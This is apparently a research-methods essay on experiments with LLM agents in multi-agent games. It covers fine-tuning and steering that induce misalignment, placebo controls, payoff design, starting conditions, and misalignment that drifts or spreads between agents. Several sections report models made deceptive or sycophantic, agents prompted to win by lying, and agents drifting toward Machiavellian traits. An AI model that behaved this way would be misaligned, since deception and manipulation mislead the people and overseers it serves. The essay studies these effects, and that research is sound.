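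Length can also differ during testing. Herbster and colleagues found that an aligned model's answers in their compassion tests were several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) long, far longer than those of malicious or steered versions, so they compared some measures over only the first 50 tokens. In a simulation, longer replies also give the other agents more to read, which could change the outcome without any change in objectives.

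### Several kinds of misalignment at once

Fine-tuning rarely changes only one trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduced the EMERGE benchmark in November 2026 to measure eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The benchmark has 3,202 test items and excludes any from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 versions.

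They express each change as a fraction of the room left for it to get worse,

(new rate − old rate)/(1 − old rate).

So if a behaviour already occurs 60% of the time, a shift of 0.4 is a rise of 16 percentage points. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models, with ability and coherence in percentage points.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Ability | Coherence |
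|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B have similar averages, but Gemma became much more deceptive and hardly more sycophantic. They would therefore not be at the same alignment level in a negotiation game, where deception matters. The usual single misalignment rate, from eight open-ended questions, does not show such differences. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The rate did track the overall amount of change well (rank correlation 0.84).

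The manipulation failed for the model in the last row, Qwen3.8-27B. Fine-tuning ran normally, but the share of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. An experimenter who defined the alignment levels by training data would have used 13 "misaligned" versions of this model that behaved like the original, and would have concluded that alignment has no effect.

Ministral has the opposite problem. It lost more than 5 points of ability, which the researchers flag as a possible confound, so some of its large shift may not be misalignment. They also score only coherent answers, and Ministral's coherence fell 23 points, so the answers they scored may be unrepresentative. Because they trained each combination only once, the benchmark doesn't show how much these profiles vary by chance.

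### Placebo treatments

A placebo puts the model through the same procedure without the ingredient that should change its alignment. For fine-tuning, the placebo uses the same prompts and number of training steps, but with good answers of similar length to the bad ones. EMERGE has such controls for 12 of its 13 datasets, though without matching answer length, and they produced almost no misalignment.

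A steering experiment needs a control vector that disturbs the model as much as the real one but has no relevant meaning, usually a random direction of equal size. One random direction is not enough, since the only one used in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shifted behaviour by 7 to 8 points at high steering strengths.

A random vector can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal size in two models. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 and no alternative exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three non-random alternatives had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. If the random vector had been the only control, the Qwen effect would have seemed specific to the intended vector.

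*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) matches placebos by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts, because vectors of equal size can have very different effects. It also tests shuffled placebos, built from the same pairs of contrasting responses but with the two responses randomly swapped within each pair. Shuffling is meant to remove the meaning, but if most pairs differ along the same line, the shuffled average often still lies close to that line. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one (1 is the same direction and 0 a right angle). The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines above 0.8. Experimenters should report these cosines, because a real effect may look no better than its placebo's when the two vectors are similar.

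### A procedure fixed in advance

1. Before making any agents, write down the alignment test, the ability tests, the largest acceptable loss and what will happen to levels that fail.
2. Make a placebo for each treatment, with several random directions if the treatment is steering.
3. Test every level outside the game for alignment, ability, coherence, reply length and understanding of the rules. Use the reply format that the agents will use in the simulation.
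4. Plot each measured behaviour against the dose. Merge levels that the test can't separate, and investigate any reversal before treating the dose as a scale.
5. Drop the levels that break the rule, then test the survivors once on new questions.
6. Run the placebo agents in the games as well. The difference between them and untouched agents estimates the effect of the procedure itself.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied similar rules to seven behaviours in four models. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy in three ability tests, chose the strongest steering within each limit, and kept that choice even if it failed on new questions. The average behavioural gain barely changed, from 0.125 at selection to 0.124 afterwards. The ability limits were met less reliably, with 40 of 55 settings passing both parts of the final test under the 3-point limit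 and only 9 of 24 under the 1-point limit. Some of those failures may be noise, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

Settings chosen under the 3-point limit also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test outside the protected set by about 10 points on average. The ability tests should therefore cover the skills the game requires, such as comparing payoffs or remembering earlier rounds. Steering for hallucination worked in multiple-choice questions, but in free-text replies, hallucination rose slightly whether Raj steered towards or away from it.

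Dropping alignment levels narrows the range to which the variance shares apply, so researchers should report the measured range that remains. They should drop a failed level from every game, not just from the cells where it caused problems, and should never use the games' results to decide which levels to drop.

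## Choosing which payoffs and rules to vary

With the alignment levels measured, the experimenter can turn to the game. Changes to a payoff table come in four kinds, which partly overlap:

- **Changes of game type** alter which move is best against a cooperator or a defector.
- **Changes of ratio** keep the type but make cooperation cheaper or more expensive, as the cost-benefit ratio r does in the donation game.
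- **Equilibrium-preserving changes** alter the payoffs but leave the Nash equilibria where they were.
- **Changes of unit** multiply every player's payoffs by the same positive number.

### Four games from one table

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. The type of game depends on the signs of two differences. T − R, often called greed, is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. P − S, often called fear, is what a player gains by defecting against a defector. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, but changing T can reverse the sign of greed, and changing S can reverse the sign of fear. The table's last two columns show how large α must be for an agent to cooperate.

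| Game | T | S | Greed | Fear | α against a cooperator | α against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 | above 0.67 | above 0.25 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | any | above 0.67 |
| Chicken | 10 | 3 | 4 | −1 | above 1.33 | any |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | −1 | −1 | any | any |

In a stag hunt, a selfish player does best by matching the other's move, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In chicken, also called snowdrift or hawk-dove, a selfish player does best by making the opposite move. In harmony, a selfish player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

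Against a cooperator, the agent values cooperating at R + αR and defecting at T + αS, so it cooperates when α exceeds (T − R)/(R − S). Against a defector, the threshold is (P − S)/(T − P). In chicken, the threshold against a cooperator is 1.33, so even an agent that counts both players equally (α = 1) defects. It does so because one cooperator and one defector earn 13 points between them, while two cooperators earn only 12. If the developers wanted the highest total, a faithful agent sometimes has to defect in this game, so the outcome measure should be total payoff, not the cooperation rate.

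The table is a two-by-two factorial design, with T at 10 or 5 and S at 0 or 3. Treating T and S as two factors, rather than game type as one factor with four levels, shows whether greed or fear has more effect.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, built the same four games another way, by assigning the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 to T, R, P and S in different orders. Every prompt contains the same numbers, which is useful with language models. But the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3 in two of the games and 5 in the others, so raw scores can't be compared between games.

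Payoff ratios can matter as much as the type of game. If T falls from 10 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the α threshold for cooperating becomes 0.17 against a cooperator and 0.40 against a defector. An agent with α = 0.3 therefore cooperates only against a cooperator when T = 7, whereas it cooperates only against a defector when T = 10.

### Why payoffs should be in material terms

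These calculations keep the points players receive separate from the value they place on them. If the experimenter writes the payoffs as the agents' own utilities, raising α changes the game. At α = 0.5, the original prisoner's dilemma has utilities of 10 for T, 9 for R, 5 for S and 3 for P, which makes it a game of chicken. Above α = 0.67, it becomes a harmony game. With T = 7, raising α turns the prisoner's dilemma first into a stag hunt and then a harmony game.

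Alignment and game structure are no longer independent factors if the experimenter fixes agents' utilities instead of their material payoffs. Suppose the utilities are fixed at 10, 6, 2 and 0 for every agent. All agents then defect, whatever their level of altruism α, and alignment explains none of the variance. This happens because keeping the utilities fixed requires giving more altruistic agents a different material game, which cancels out their altruism.

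Payoffs should therefore be in material terms, such as money, computing time or fish, and the agent's concern for others should enter only through α. Salahshour and Couzin (2025) separate the two in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. Their simulated agents choose actions by subjective payoffs, which include the other player's payoff, but reproduce according to material payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, cooperation evolved once R exceeded 4, although selfish players would always defect. Altruists did well because others cooperated with them more. This required every agent to know how altruistic its partner was, which is a strong assumption.

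Even with material payoffs, α can determine whether a payoff change has any effect. *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011) simulated players on a grid and found that the results depended only on T + S when players weighted their own and their neighbours' income equally (α = 1). Raising T by 3 and lowering S by 3 therefore changes nothing for these players, but makes a dilemma much harsher for selfish ones. An experiment that varies T and S in opposite directions should find a large interaction between payoffs and alignment.

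For language models, the payoff table is part of the game factor, and any sentence about what the agent should want is part of the alignment factor. The standard prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* never stated the player's goal. Adding a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered reduced pointless contributions in most models. The goal sentence should therefore stay the same when the payoffs change.

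### Changes that leave the equilibria alone

A selfish player compares only its own moves, so a bonus it receives whichever move it makes should not affect its choice. In a two-player game, adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs against a given move by the other player leaves the equilibria unchanged, as does multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number. In *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) use these two operations to reduce the eight payoffs of a general two-by-two game to two numbers. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) gives a related test, by which two games are strategically equivalent exactly when subtracting one game's payoffs from the other's leaves a game in which every player is indifferent between all its moves.

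This invariance holds only for selfish players. Suppose each player receives 4 extra points whenever the other cooperates, so T rises to 14 and R to 10. Greed and fear are still 4 and 2, but cooperating now does more for the other player, and the thresholds for α fall from 0.67 and 0.25 to 0.40 and 0.17. An agent with α = 0.5 that used to defect against a cooperator now cooperates. Raising b in the donation game while holding c constant has the same effect. Such changes are a good test of whether an agent cares about the other player's payoff, since selfish agents should ignore them.

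Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, tested Claude 3 Opus on versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs but the same equilibria. One version had T = 301, R = 300, P = 1 and S = 0, and another had T = 5, R = 3, P = −299 and S = −300. When two copies of the model played each other, both defected much less often in these versions than in the traditional one. Hua and colleagues conclude that the model is either not consistently rational or swayed by irrational factors.

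That conclusion doesn't follow, because the new payoffs meant cooperation required almost no sacrifice. In the first version, a player gives up 1 point to give the other 300, so an agent with α above 0.0033 should cooperate. In the second, 0.0066 is enough. With the prison sentences Hua and colleagues use to introduce the game (0, 1, 3 and 5 years), the thresholds are 0.25 against a cooperator and 0.67 against a defector. A consistent agent with very little altruism would therefore behave much as Claude did. The evidence is also thin, since each version was run only ten times. In the stag hunts they tested, only the equilibria without randomisation stayed the same across versions. In the third equilibrium, players randomise, and each chooses the cooperative move with probability 1/300 in one version and 1/103 in the other.

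*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that models respond to payoffs that should not affect their choice. It uses a version of matching pennies in which Row wants to match Column's move and Column wants to mismatch. Row earns k times a base prize when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other has no better move. Column's prizes never change, so Row should play Top half the time at every k. Column should play Left with probability 1/k.

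All six models, when allowed to reason, played Top more often as their own prize rose. At k = 8 they chose it 95% to 99.7% of the time, close to the 96% of people in the original experiment. Altruism is an unlikely explanation. A Column player that expected Top at k = 8 would choose Left if its α were above 1/7, because Left gives Row eight times as much as Right does and gives Column one base prize less. But most models playing Column moved away from Left when k rose from 2 to 4.

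At k = 2, the models almost always chose whichever move the prompt listed first. Because Foster had listed each move first equally often, the models chose Top about half the time and appeared to randomise correctly. If every prompt had used the same order, they would have chosen Top nearly 100% or nearly 0% of the time.

Changing the unit of payoff for every player should have no effect on selfish or altruistic agents, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that cooperation shifted with the unit. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to which payoff changes a language model will ignore.

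### Number of agents

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (October 2025) examined populations in which randomly paired agents score points by choosing the same word from two options. The researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories of its last five encounters, which let them simulate very large populations without running the model again.

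Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large populations of Llama agents never reached agreement.

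Population size could also reverse a model's preference. A single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The first few choices usually decide the result in a small population, so it reflects what individuals prefer before they interact. Chance variation in those choices averages out in a large population, and the way agents respond to one another matters more. An experiment with only four agents could therefore show the wrong direction for a collective effect.

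Changing the number of agents usually changes the payoffs too. In the public goods game described earlier, ten players share a tripled pool, so each token returns 0.3 to every player. An agent contributes if its α towards each of the others exceeds 0.26. With twenty players and the pool still tripled, each token returns only 0.15 and the threshold rises to 0.30. If the experimenter instead keeps the return at 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.12. A report of the experiment should say whether the multiplier or the return per token stayed constant.

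Group size also differs from population size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used six-player games throughout and calculated which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. The model that contributed least did best in a population of six, but in a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

### Length, information and communication

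If selfish players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so none in the round before, and so on back to the start. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, therefore treats an unknown end as crucial. The useful parameter to vary is w, the probability of another round. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 4 points once but loses 4 in every later round if the partner never cooperates again. Selfish players can sustain cooperation if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5. Lowering T to 7 reduces this threshold to 0.2.

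Experimenters can also vary what agents know about the payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a shared-resource simulation that hides the payoff function, the formula connecting harvesting effort to reward. Agents choose their effort and see their own results, those of a few others and the remaining stock. Gupta and colleagues worry that models given explicit payoffs may simply repeat strategies from their training data.

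The experimenter still knows the formula and can use it to calculate a theoretical benchmark. The resource grows fastest at half its maximum size, and the largest sustainable harvest per round is a quarter of the growth rate times that maximum. Dividing actual harvests by this figure makes rich and poor environments comparable. However, the framework also adds punishment, imitation of successful agents and votes on group rules, so comparing it with an ordinary game would not isolate the effect of hiding the payoffs. Running the same simulation with and without the formula in the prompt would isolate that effect.

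Communication can have a large effect even when messages are not binding. In Lorè and colleagues' games, agents running on four small models changed their move 64% of the time without messages, but only 19% of the time when they could exchange one sentence before each round. Messages also raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Without them, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched moves after every round in 591 of 600 harmony games, even though cooperating was always better. Harmony is a useful control because agents that fail to cooperate there may not be responding to the payoffs at all.

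### Sanctions and contracts

Some rules are equivalent to payoff changes. A fine on defectors lowers both T and P by the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of being caught. An expected fine between 2 and 4 points turns the original prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, and a larger one turns it into a harmony game. A contract under which each player pays the other for cooperating has the same thresholds, but it moves points between players instead of removing them.

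If the agents have to enforce the fine themselves, they face a second dilemma. In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a selfish agent may leave the punishing to others. The size of the fine alone then doesn't predict the result.

*CoopEval* lets agents propose contracts and vote on them. This is realistic, but it makes the contract partly an outcome of the agents' alignment. To cross contracts with alignment, the experimenter should impose the same contract on every group.

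### Making a short list

A parameter is worth varying if theory predicts its effect, it has a plausible counterpart in the systems under study, and the experimenter can justify the range of values tested. The table applies these criteria to agents trading on an online marketplace, using the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma.

| Parameter | Prediction | Counterpart | Source for the range |
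|---|---|---|---|
| Greed, T − R | Raises the α needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Profit from cheating an honest partner | Transaction records |
| Probability of another round | Selfish agents can sustain cooperation from 0.5 | Repeat custom | Share of customers who return |
| Expected fine | Cooperation is always best above 4 | Penalty times detection rate | Platform rules and enforcement records |
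| Number of agents | Depends on what stays constant | Traders in one market | Activity logs |

Free communication is harder to justify by the first criterion, because in theory messages can be either informative or meaningless. It may still be worth including if the real agents can talk, but a null result will be harder to interpret.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows why it helps to predict exactly where the best policy changes. Six players start with 40 units each, and if they contribute less than 120 in total, they lose whatever they have left with probability p. Each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average if nobody contributes, and 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the target, so contributing is better for the group only when p is above 0.5. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk, and four contributed even at zero risk, where it helped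 nobody. Several could identify which policy left players with more at each risk level, but still didn't change their contributions. Without the predicted change at 0.5, this behavior might have looked like steady cooperation.

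## Starting conditions and alignment that changes during a run

A game with fixed payoffs can have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, players can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on how they begin. A process is path-dependent when its early history affects where it ends, and an experiment on such a process needs to include the starting condition as a third factor, alongside alignment and the game.

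### Three kinds of starting condition

The initial mix of behaviours is the easiest starting condition to set. The experimenter chooses how many agents begin as cooperators, or how many hold each of two opinions.

The initial stock of a shared resource can matter as much. Suppose a lake's fish stock S grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) each round, and the agents together catch 6.4 fish per round whatever the stock. Growth equals the catch at S = 20 and at S = 80. The stock settles at 80 if it starts above 20, and the fish die out if it starts below 20. If greedier agents catch 8.4 fish per round, the threshold for survival rises to 30. The fish survive in both groups' lakes when each starts with 50 fish. When each starts with 25, only the greedier group empties its lake, so the effect of alignment depends on the starting stock.

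A message history is the record of earlier moves and conversation that an agent reads before its first decision. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) tested language models in a game with network effects, where the value of joining depends on how many others join. The histories changed what the models did, even though they are irrelevant in the classical equilibrium.

An agent's history can also change how it behaves in general. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave each of 50 agents a fixed persona and a memory that the agent wrote itself, and let them talk freely on three simulated social platforms. They then swapped memories or personas between saved copies of agents. Either swap moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the other agent on a set of personality measures, and swapping memories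 had slightly more effect. All twenty pairs tested included the same strongly authoritarian agent, so milder histories may matter less.

An experimenter can make history a factor by writing a cooperative transcript and a hostile one of equal length, then testing each with agents at every alignment level. Transcripts from earlier runs are more realistic, but they partly reflect the alignment of the agents that produced them. Giving each transcript to agents at every level keeps the history from varying with the alignment of the agents being tested.

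### Starting conditions and random seeds

Two runs can begin in the same state and still end differently, because chance decides who acts first and which words a model produces. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents choose four songs from a list of 48 unfamiliar titles, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. For each of 13 models, they ran 16 separate worlds of 720 agents in which each agent could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The list was in random order in eight worlds and put the most recommended songs first in the other eight. Every world began with no recommendations, yet different songs became popular in different worlds. With the ordered list, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did,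 for all 13 models.

Chance had less effect in a simulation by Alisch and colleagues. They ran it ten times from identical starting conditions, and 32 of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour were stable across runs.

In an experiment from Qian (2026), *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions. Position 0, the target, carried a bonus, while a competing reward rose to a peak at position 12. When the bonus was at least twice the peak reward, every copy was at position 0 in all eight runs. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended at or near the peak and one ended almost exactly on target. When runs split like this, experimenters should report how many ended in each state, because the average position, 10.6 in this case, doesn't show that one run came out aligned.

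The starting condition is a factor whose levels the experimenter chooses, while different seeds provide the replicates. If the program draws the initial mix of agents at random, the starting condition also varies with the seed. For example, giving each of 50 agents a 70% chance of starting as a cooperator produces about 29 to 41 cooperators, a range that may include a tipping point. It is better to start with exactly 35 cooperators and use the seed to select which agents they are.

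### When the starting majority decides

De Marzo and colleagues worked out when the initial mix of opinions matters. Their experiment with 50 copies of Gemma was one case in a study of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics from abortion to pizza versus pasta. They describe a population by its collective opinion m, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is the number of copies holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total.

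They ran the Gemma case 25 times from each of seven starting values. As described earlier, an even split and a majority of 45 to 5 led to opposite results. With a majority of 35 to 15 (m = −0.4), some runs reached one result and some the other, so chance decided the outcome.

For each model and pair, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often a copy chose the first opinion at different values of m. One formula fitted almost all the results:

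P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The bias h is the model's leaning towards the first opinion, and β is the strength of the majority's pull. With β = 2, a copy that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time if h = 0.1 and 83% of the time if h = 0.4.

The population stops drifting when copies choose the first opinion exactly as often as they already hold it. The fraction holding it is (1 + m)/2, and setting P(m) equal to this gives

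m = tanh[β(m + h)].

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the solutions of this equation are 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is unstable, so a large population that starts above −0.20 rises to 0.97, and one that starts below it falls to −0.93. The disfavoured opinion therefore wins if more than about 60% of the copies hold it at the start. For h = 0.4, the only solution is 0.99, and the favoured opinion wins whatever the starting split.

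The boundary between these cases lies where the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, because there the unstable solution merges with one of the stable ones. At that point the curve and the line have the same slope, which is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and at an equilibrium this equals β(1 − m²). Setting it to 1 gives m = ±s, where

s = √(1 − 1/β).

Solving the equilibrium equation for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If the bias is positive, the state that disappears is the negative one, so m = −s and the critical bias is

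h_c = s − artanh(s)/β.

Two stable states exist when β is above 1 and the bias, in either direction, is smaller than h_c. For β = 2, s is 0.71 and artanh(s) is 0.88, so h_c is about 0.27. There are therefore two stable states with a bias of 0.1 but only one with a bias of 0.4.

The two-state region contained more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the region's boundary with 20 random pairs per model, starting each population with about 95% of copies on the disfavoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one.

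The starting mix can therefore explain a lot of the variance or none, depending on the range of starting values. Suppose β = 2, half the populations have a bias of h = 0.1 and half have h = 0.4, and the starting values of m are spread evenly from −1 to 1. In large populations, the starting mix then explains about 37.5% of the variance in which side wins, the bias explains 25%, and their interaction explains the other 37.5%. If every run instead starts with at least half the agents on the favoured side, that side always wins and there is no variance to explain.

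The boundary also depends on details of the set-up. Five prompt wordings all produced the same S-shape, but some changed β and h enough to move a pair from one region to the other. Larger populations had a weaker bias, so they are, if anything, easier to trap on the disfavoured side.

It is unclear whether more capable models are more at risk. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely, but in the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index were less susceptible. Reasoning may explain the difference, because De Marzo and colleagues turned it off or down in every model that offered it, while most of the least susceptible models in the song experiment were reasoning models. The agents in the song experiment also had lyrics to judge, while De Marzo's agents saw only one another's opinions.

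De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it settles against its own bias, but that bias, h, is only a leaning towards an opinion. Copies of a model that lean towards pasta but settle on pizza have not departed from anyone's intentions. If developers want a model to stay neutral on political questions, a model that follows their intentions perfectly has h = 0, which is where the starting majority has the most influence. The agents also received no payoffs, so the study shows how starting conditions interact with a model's properties but does not test the effect of game structure.

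### Hysteresis

A population with two stable states may not change back when the cause of a change is removed, which is called hysteresis. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 ordinary Gemma copies, and the population switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the population has only one stable state, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

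They also changed the number of stubborn agents in steps, from 30 on one side through zero to 30 on the other, and then back. With the same number of stubborn agents, the ordinary copies could hold either opinion, depending on the direction of the sweep. The formula predicts similar behaviour if the bias h changes. With β = 2, a population that holds the first opinion switches when h falls below −0.27 and switches back only when h rises above 0.27.

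Each cell should start with a new population. Carrying a population over from one setting to the next saves computing time, but it makes each result depend on the order of the settings. An experimenter studying hysteresis should run the sweep in both directions and report both curves.

### A farming economy that selects against alignment

In De Marzo's experiments, the population changed even though each copy followed the same rule throughout. Agents that keep memories or rewrite their own instructions can also change individually. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned models became less aligned as they adapted to their own experience, and that successful violations spread quickly between agents.

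*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates an economy in which this kind of change builds up over 100 rounds. A language model runs 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm can trade to make beer. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms die, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to acquire the replacements. A new farm inherits its owner's constitution, a short list of written principles. Each farm also revises its constitution every round, and there is a 25% chance that the model rewrites one principle from scratch using that farm's latest results. Farms that send more beer to humans expand more slowly, so selection works against generosity.

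Chassang ran the economy ten times with each of four starting constitutions:

- **Altruists** return at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- **Enforcers** do the same but refuse partners who don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcers** also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** return half when their partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. They apply the full trading restrictions only if farms returned more than 40% on average in the previous round.

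| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total sent | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Simple altruism broke down first. Enforcement lasted longer and declined gradually. Norm enforcement lasted longer still but collapsed more steeply once selfish farms had become established. By rounds 80 to 100, farms in all three treatments were sending only about 6% of their beer to humans. Pragmatic enforcement declined too, but farms using it sent a larger share throughout than farms using either of the stricter kinds. Norm enforcers sent hardly more beer in total than ordinary enforcers because they refused so many trades.

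Chassang's simplified model helps explain the steep collapse. Let u be the fraction of selfish farms, and let enforcers send a share s of their beer to humans. Enforcers refuse selfish partners, so each type trades only with its own kind. A selfish farm meets another selfish farm with probability u and invests all its beer. An enforcer meets another enforcer with probability 1 − u and invests 1 − s of it. The two types expand equally fast when

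u = (1 − s)(1 − u), or u = (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If enforcers give away half their beer, the tipping point is u = 1/3. Selfish farms die out below it and take over above it, so this economy also has two stable states. The aligned state is less secure, because random changes have to convert only a third of an aligned population to tip it towards selfishness, but two-thirds of a selfish population to tip it back. In a population of ten, a single selfish farm is 512 times as likely to take over from enforcers as a single enforcer is to take over from selfish farms. Pragmatic enforcers reduce this disadvantage by giving up less when few others share.

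The first three constitutions made the same initial commitment to humans, so the differences between them came from how long that commitment lasted. Chassang measures alignment by the share of beer sent to humans, but that share is an outcome of the game. To compare the effects of alignment and game structure, an experimenter would need to score the constitutions' alignment separately from the game's outcomes.

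The results also combine two causes of decline in the average share of beer sent to humans, selection among farms and farms' revisions to their own constitutions. Suppose half of 100 farms send 50% of their beer to humans, the other half send none, and all of them trade. The generous farms make a third of the total investment. If 20 farms of each type die, the generous farms gain about 13 of the 40 replacements, and their number falls from 50 to about 43. This selection lowers the average share sent from 25% to 21.7%. If the generous farms then cut their own share from 50% to 45%, the average falls to 19.5%. Assigning new farms at random would remove the selection effect, and freezing the constitutions would remove the effect of revision.

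### Misalignment that spreads in conversation

Agents can also change within a short game, without selection or written revisions. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three language models play five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt, with a brief conversation before each decision. They measured 12 traits with yes-or-no questions before and after play. In some groups, all three players had the same neutral prompt, which called them competitive game players. In others, one player had that prompt, one had a benevolent prompt and one was told to win by any means, including lying.

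The table shows how the neutral player's scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Agreeableness, neutral group | Agreeableness, mixed group | Machiavellianism, neutral group | Machiavellianism, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

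Llama and DeepSeek agents became more antisocial even among neutral players, and more so with a malicious player in the group. Qwen and gpt-oss agents mostly did not. The assumption that alignment stays fixed would therefore be wrong within five rounds for Llama agents, but might do little harm for gpt-oss agents.

Repeating the original prompt before every turn is an obvious way to hold alignment constant, but it made the drift worse in several cases. In mixed groups, Llama's loss of agreeableness grew from 0.32 to 0.46. Chang and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves out traits the model had from the start. Adding statements of those traits reduced the loss to 0.06. But the prompt also described the model as competitive, so repeating it may have made the model more competitive.

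Comparing scores before and after play does not show whether the interaction caused the change. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) includes a control for this. Ten agents with firm views for or against electric-vehicle subsidies answered the same questionnaire for 20 rounds, with or without discussion. Every agent stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents did with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Claude agents moved an average of 0.51 with discussion and 0.26 without it, so about half the movement would have happened without discussion. GPT-4.1 agents all kept their side and moved slightly less with discussion (0.16) than without it (0.19).

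The no-discussion control mattered even more for agents with less committed personas. The spread of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents shrank by about two-thirds both with and without discussion, so the shrinkage does not by itself show conformity. These figures come from three to five runs per condition, and fidelity here means only keeping an assigned stance. The control also removed the task of writing statements, so comparing it with the discussion condition does not isolate the effect of hearing other agents.

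### Separating initial fidelity from fidelity over time

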